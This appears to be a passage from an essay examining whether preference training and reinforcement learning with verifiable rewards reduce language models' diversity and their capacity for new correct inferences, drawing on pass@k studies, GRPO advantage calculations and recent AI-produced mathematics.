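The exponent on π_ref exceeds 1 whenever α is positive, so training exaggerates the differences between the base model's probabilities. Suppose the base model gives two equally good answers probabilities of 80% and 20%, and α is 0.5. With β = 1, the probabilities become 89% and 11%. With β = 0.2, they become 99.2% and 0.8%, so the less common answer almost disappears although no rater thought it was worse.

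This could affect new correct inferences, to which a base model may assign low probability because its training data contained nothing like them. If a familiar answer is ten times as probable as a new one, the familiar answer gains 0.5 × ln 10, or about 1.15, in reward. When the two are otherwise equally good, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that raters choose the familiar one 76% of the time. The new answer has to seem better by 1.15 to be chosen half the time. Raters may give it that much credit if they can follow its argument, but otherwise they have no reason to.

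These calculations are only illustrative. The estimates of α use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, so for long responses the estimates can't be used in it directly. HelpSteer's correctness ratings may also miss differences in accuracy, in which case some of the apparent bias would be a reasonable preference for likelier claims.

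Much of the lost variety seems recoverable. When researchers asked a model five times for a joke about coffee, it gave the same pun about a mugging each time. In creative writing, asking for several responses together with their probabilities made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly, and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. The researchers report no loss of factual accuracy. So at least in creative writing, training seems to change a model's default responses much more than the range of responses it can produce.

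*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares the diversity of models' outputs with a target and finds that some models are too diverse. Supervised fine-tuning can bring a model closer to the target, whether its outputs are too diverse or not diverse enough. The paper distinguishes this from preference training, which earlier work has shown to reduce diversity. It also notes that collecting more comparisons doesn't remove raters' typicality bias, because a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly also reproduces the bias.

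Developers can try to counteract the narrowing during training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes one method that keeps rare but high-quality responses when selecting training data, and another that rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. A reward for novelty could encourage fabrication, because an invented fact is often surprising, so developers would need to pair it with a test of truth, as HARPO pairs its writing reward with a test of faithfulness.

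### Does reinforcement learning extend reasoning?

Other experiments test models on hard problems after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program rewards a response if its final answer matches a key or its code passes a set of tests. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A high pass@1 means the model is reliable, while a high pass@256 means it can solve many problems given enough attempts.

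Training can make a model more reliable on some problems while removing its ability to solve others. For example, a model might start with a 5% chance of solving each of two problems, A and B, and after training solve A reliably but be unable to solve B.

| | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 5% | 5% | Almost 100% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

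In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that trained models did better with one attempt at problems in mathematics, programming and image reasoning, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained counterpart within 128 attempts. In a separate run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts gradually fell.

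On a set of competition problems, the trained model solved almost none that its base model couldn't. Yue and colleagues also examined the trained model's solutions to two problems and found that the base model assigned those solutions high probabilities. They conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but doesn't add new ways of reasoning. The comparison of which problems each model solved is better evidence for this than the probabilities, because two problems are too few to support a claim about all of a model's reasoning.

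Making the trained model's outputs as random as the base model's recovered only a little of the difference, so less varied sampling explains only a small part of it. In contrast, distillation, which trains a small model on solutions written by a stronger one, raised pass@k at every k.

#### Lucky answers

A model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and with hundreds of attempts it is more likely to do so at least once. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this inflates base models' scores. It proposes CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one attempt has both a correct answer and correct reasoning. Another language model judged the reasoning, and the researchers confirmed its reliability with manual checks. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter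 model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

They also prove that a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Let correct reasoning lead to a right answer with probability a, and faulty reasoning with a lower probability b. If a share c of the responses reason correctly, the expected advantages under GRPO are

- (1 − c)(a − b)/σ for correct reasoning
- −c(a − b)/σ for faulty reasoning

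where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If a is 0.9, b is 0.3 and c is 0.2, these are about +0.97 and −0.24, so correct reasoning becomes more common.

These are averages, and in the same example a response that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning has an advantage of +1.18. Training therefore reinforces some bad reasoning even while good reasoning gains overall. The theorem also assumes the rewards within a group differ, so it doesn't apply to problems the model fails on every attempt, where new reasoning would matter most.

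Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky answers by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in two maths sets. In GSM8K, the base model solved 25 such problems and gave at least one sound solution to 24 of them. These checks cover few maths problems, but the same pattern appeared in programming, where it is hard to explain by luck alone because guesses are very unlikely to pass all the tests. The pattern isn't universal, since Wen, Liu and colleagues point to another group's model that did improve at large k, including on a recent programming benchmark.

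#### Problems on which every attempt fails

GRPO compares responses within a group, so a problem on which every response fails contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem produces at least one correct solution in about 8% of groups of eight.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to make these problems useful for training. They sampled up to 256 solutions to each problem to find those the model rarely or never solved. They then fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and applied ordinary GRPO to problems in a suitable range of difficulty. They repeated this three times.

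Across five models and three sets of maths problems, the method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points from its level before training, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Training can therefore extend what a model can solve, but here it did so with a teacher's help, which is consistent with Yue and colleagues' findings on distillation. The small drop under ordinary RLVR also suggests that narrowing may be slight on average, at least within 256 attempts.

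#### What this implies for new truths

All these problems have answer keys, so solving one doesn't produce a new truth. RLVR also doesn't penalise a claim for lacking a source. If it narrows a model's reasoning, it does so by concentrating probability on solutions that have already earned rewards. The four-premise argument describes a different mechanism, but developers who train against fabrication with reinforcement learning could still see both effects.

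How much this narrowing matters depends on whether someone can recognise a correct answer. With a proof checker, a researcher could sample a thousand attempts and keep the one that works, so losing rare solutions would mean losing discoveries. If nobody can tell which of 256 attempts is correct, having a correct one among them is of little use. The more reliable model may then give users more correct answers, even if the base model could in principle produce more of them.

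### New mathematics

The strongest evidence against the charge comes from trained models that have produced new mathematics. The prominent examples from autumn 2026 are the FrontierMath Erdős results from Epoch AI, a research organisation that evaluates models, and the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI published in October. The strongest form of the charge is that a model can no longer make new correct inferences after training that penalises fabrication. A single result that is both new and correct would refute this, provided that the model that produced it was trained in this way.

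Mathematics is unusually well suited to this because a proof checker can test the steps of a formal proof without needing a source for the conclusion.

Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the author says it means. If the author translated the definitions wrongly, a program can correctly verify a proof of a weaker theorem than the one in the manuscript's title. A proof written only in ordinary mathematical language has to be read by a mathematician, and until then a fabricated step could go unnoticed.

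A formal proof also doesn't show that a theorem is new, so a literature search is still needed. A mistake in that search is less serious than a mistake in a support test, because if the search misses an earlier paper, the model gets credit for a theorem someone else proved first, but the theorem is still true.

These results can't show how training against fabrication affected the number of discoveries. OpenAI's total of 722 published manuscripts would be the same whether the training had no effect or halved the number from 1,444. To measure the effect, someone would have to compare the model with a version that had the same training apart from the penalties on fabrication, giving both the same problems and the same number of attempts.

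A newer model might make more discoveries than an older one even if the penalties reduced how many it made, because a larger base model, more training on mathematics and longer reasoning can each lead to more discoveries. A published collection also leaves out failed attempts, which would show how often the model guessed or gave up.

We also can't infer much from these results about subjects without formal proof. A model rewarded for proofs in mathematics and for agreement with sources in history could become bolder in mathematics and more cautious in history. A new theorem from the model would then not be evidence that it still offers new explanations of why a treaty failed.

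### The missing comparison

None of these experiments measures the number of true new claims a model makes before and after training against fabrication. RLAC's biographies contained slightly more correct facts after training, but the checker accepted a fact only if Wikipedia supported it, so none of them was new. The theorems on breadth don't settle the question either, because under them feedback can help or have no effect, depending on what the labels mean.

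A direct test would be to train three copies of one model with different rewards. One copy would lose reward for claims that no source supports, another only for claims that a source contradicts, and the third would have no factual penalty. All three would then answer questions whose answers follow from facts in the training data but were published only after that data ended. The questions could cover recent theorems or scientific findings that someone could have predicted from earlier results. Researchers would need to judge the answers with a different checker from the one used in training and give every copy the same number of attempts.

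The results would have to include the number of correct answers as well as the error rate. Suppose the copy without a factual penalty gives 100 correct new answers and 400 wrong ones on a thousand questions. If a penalised copy gives 90 correct and 90 wrong, the penalty has removed most of the wrong answers and few of the correct ones. If it gives 30 correct and 30 wrong, the penalty has removed most of the correct answers too. A hallucination rate based only on attempted answers would be 50% in both cases.
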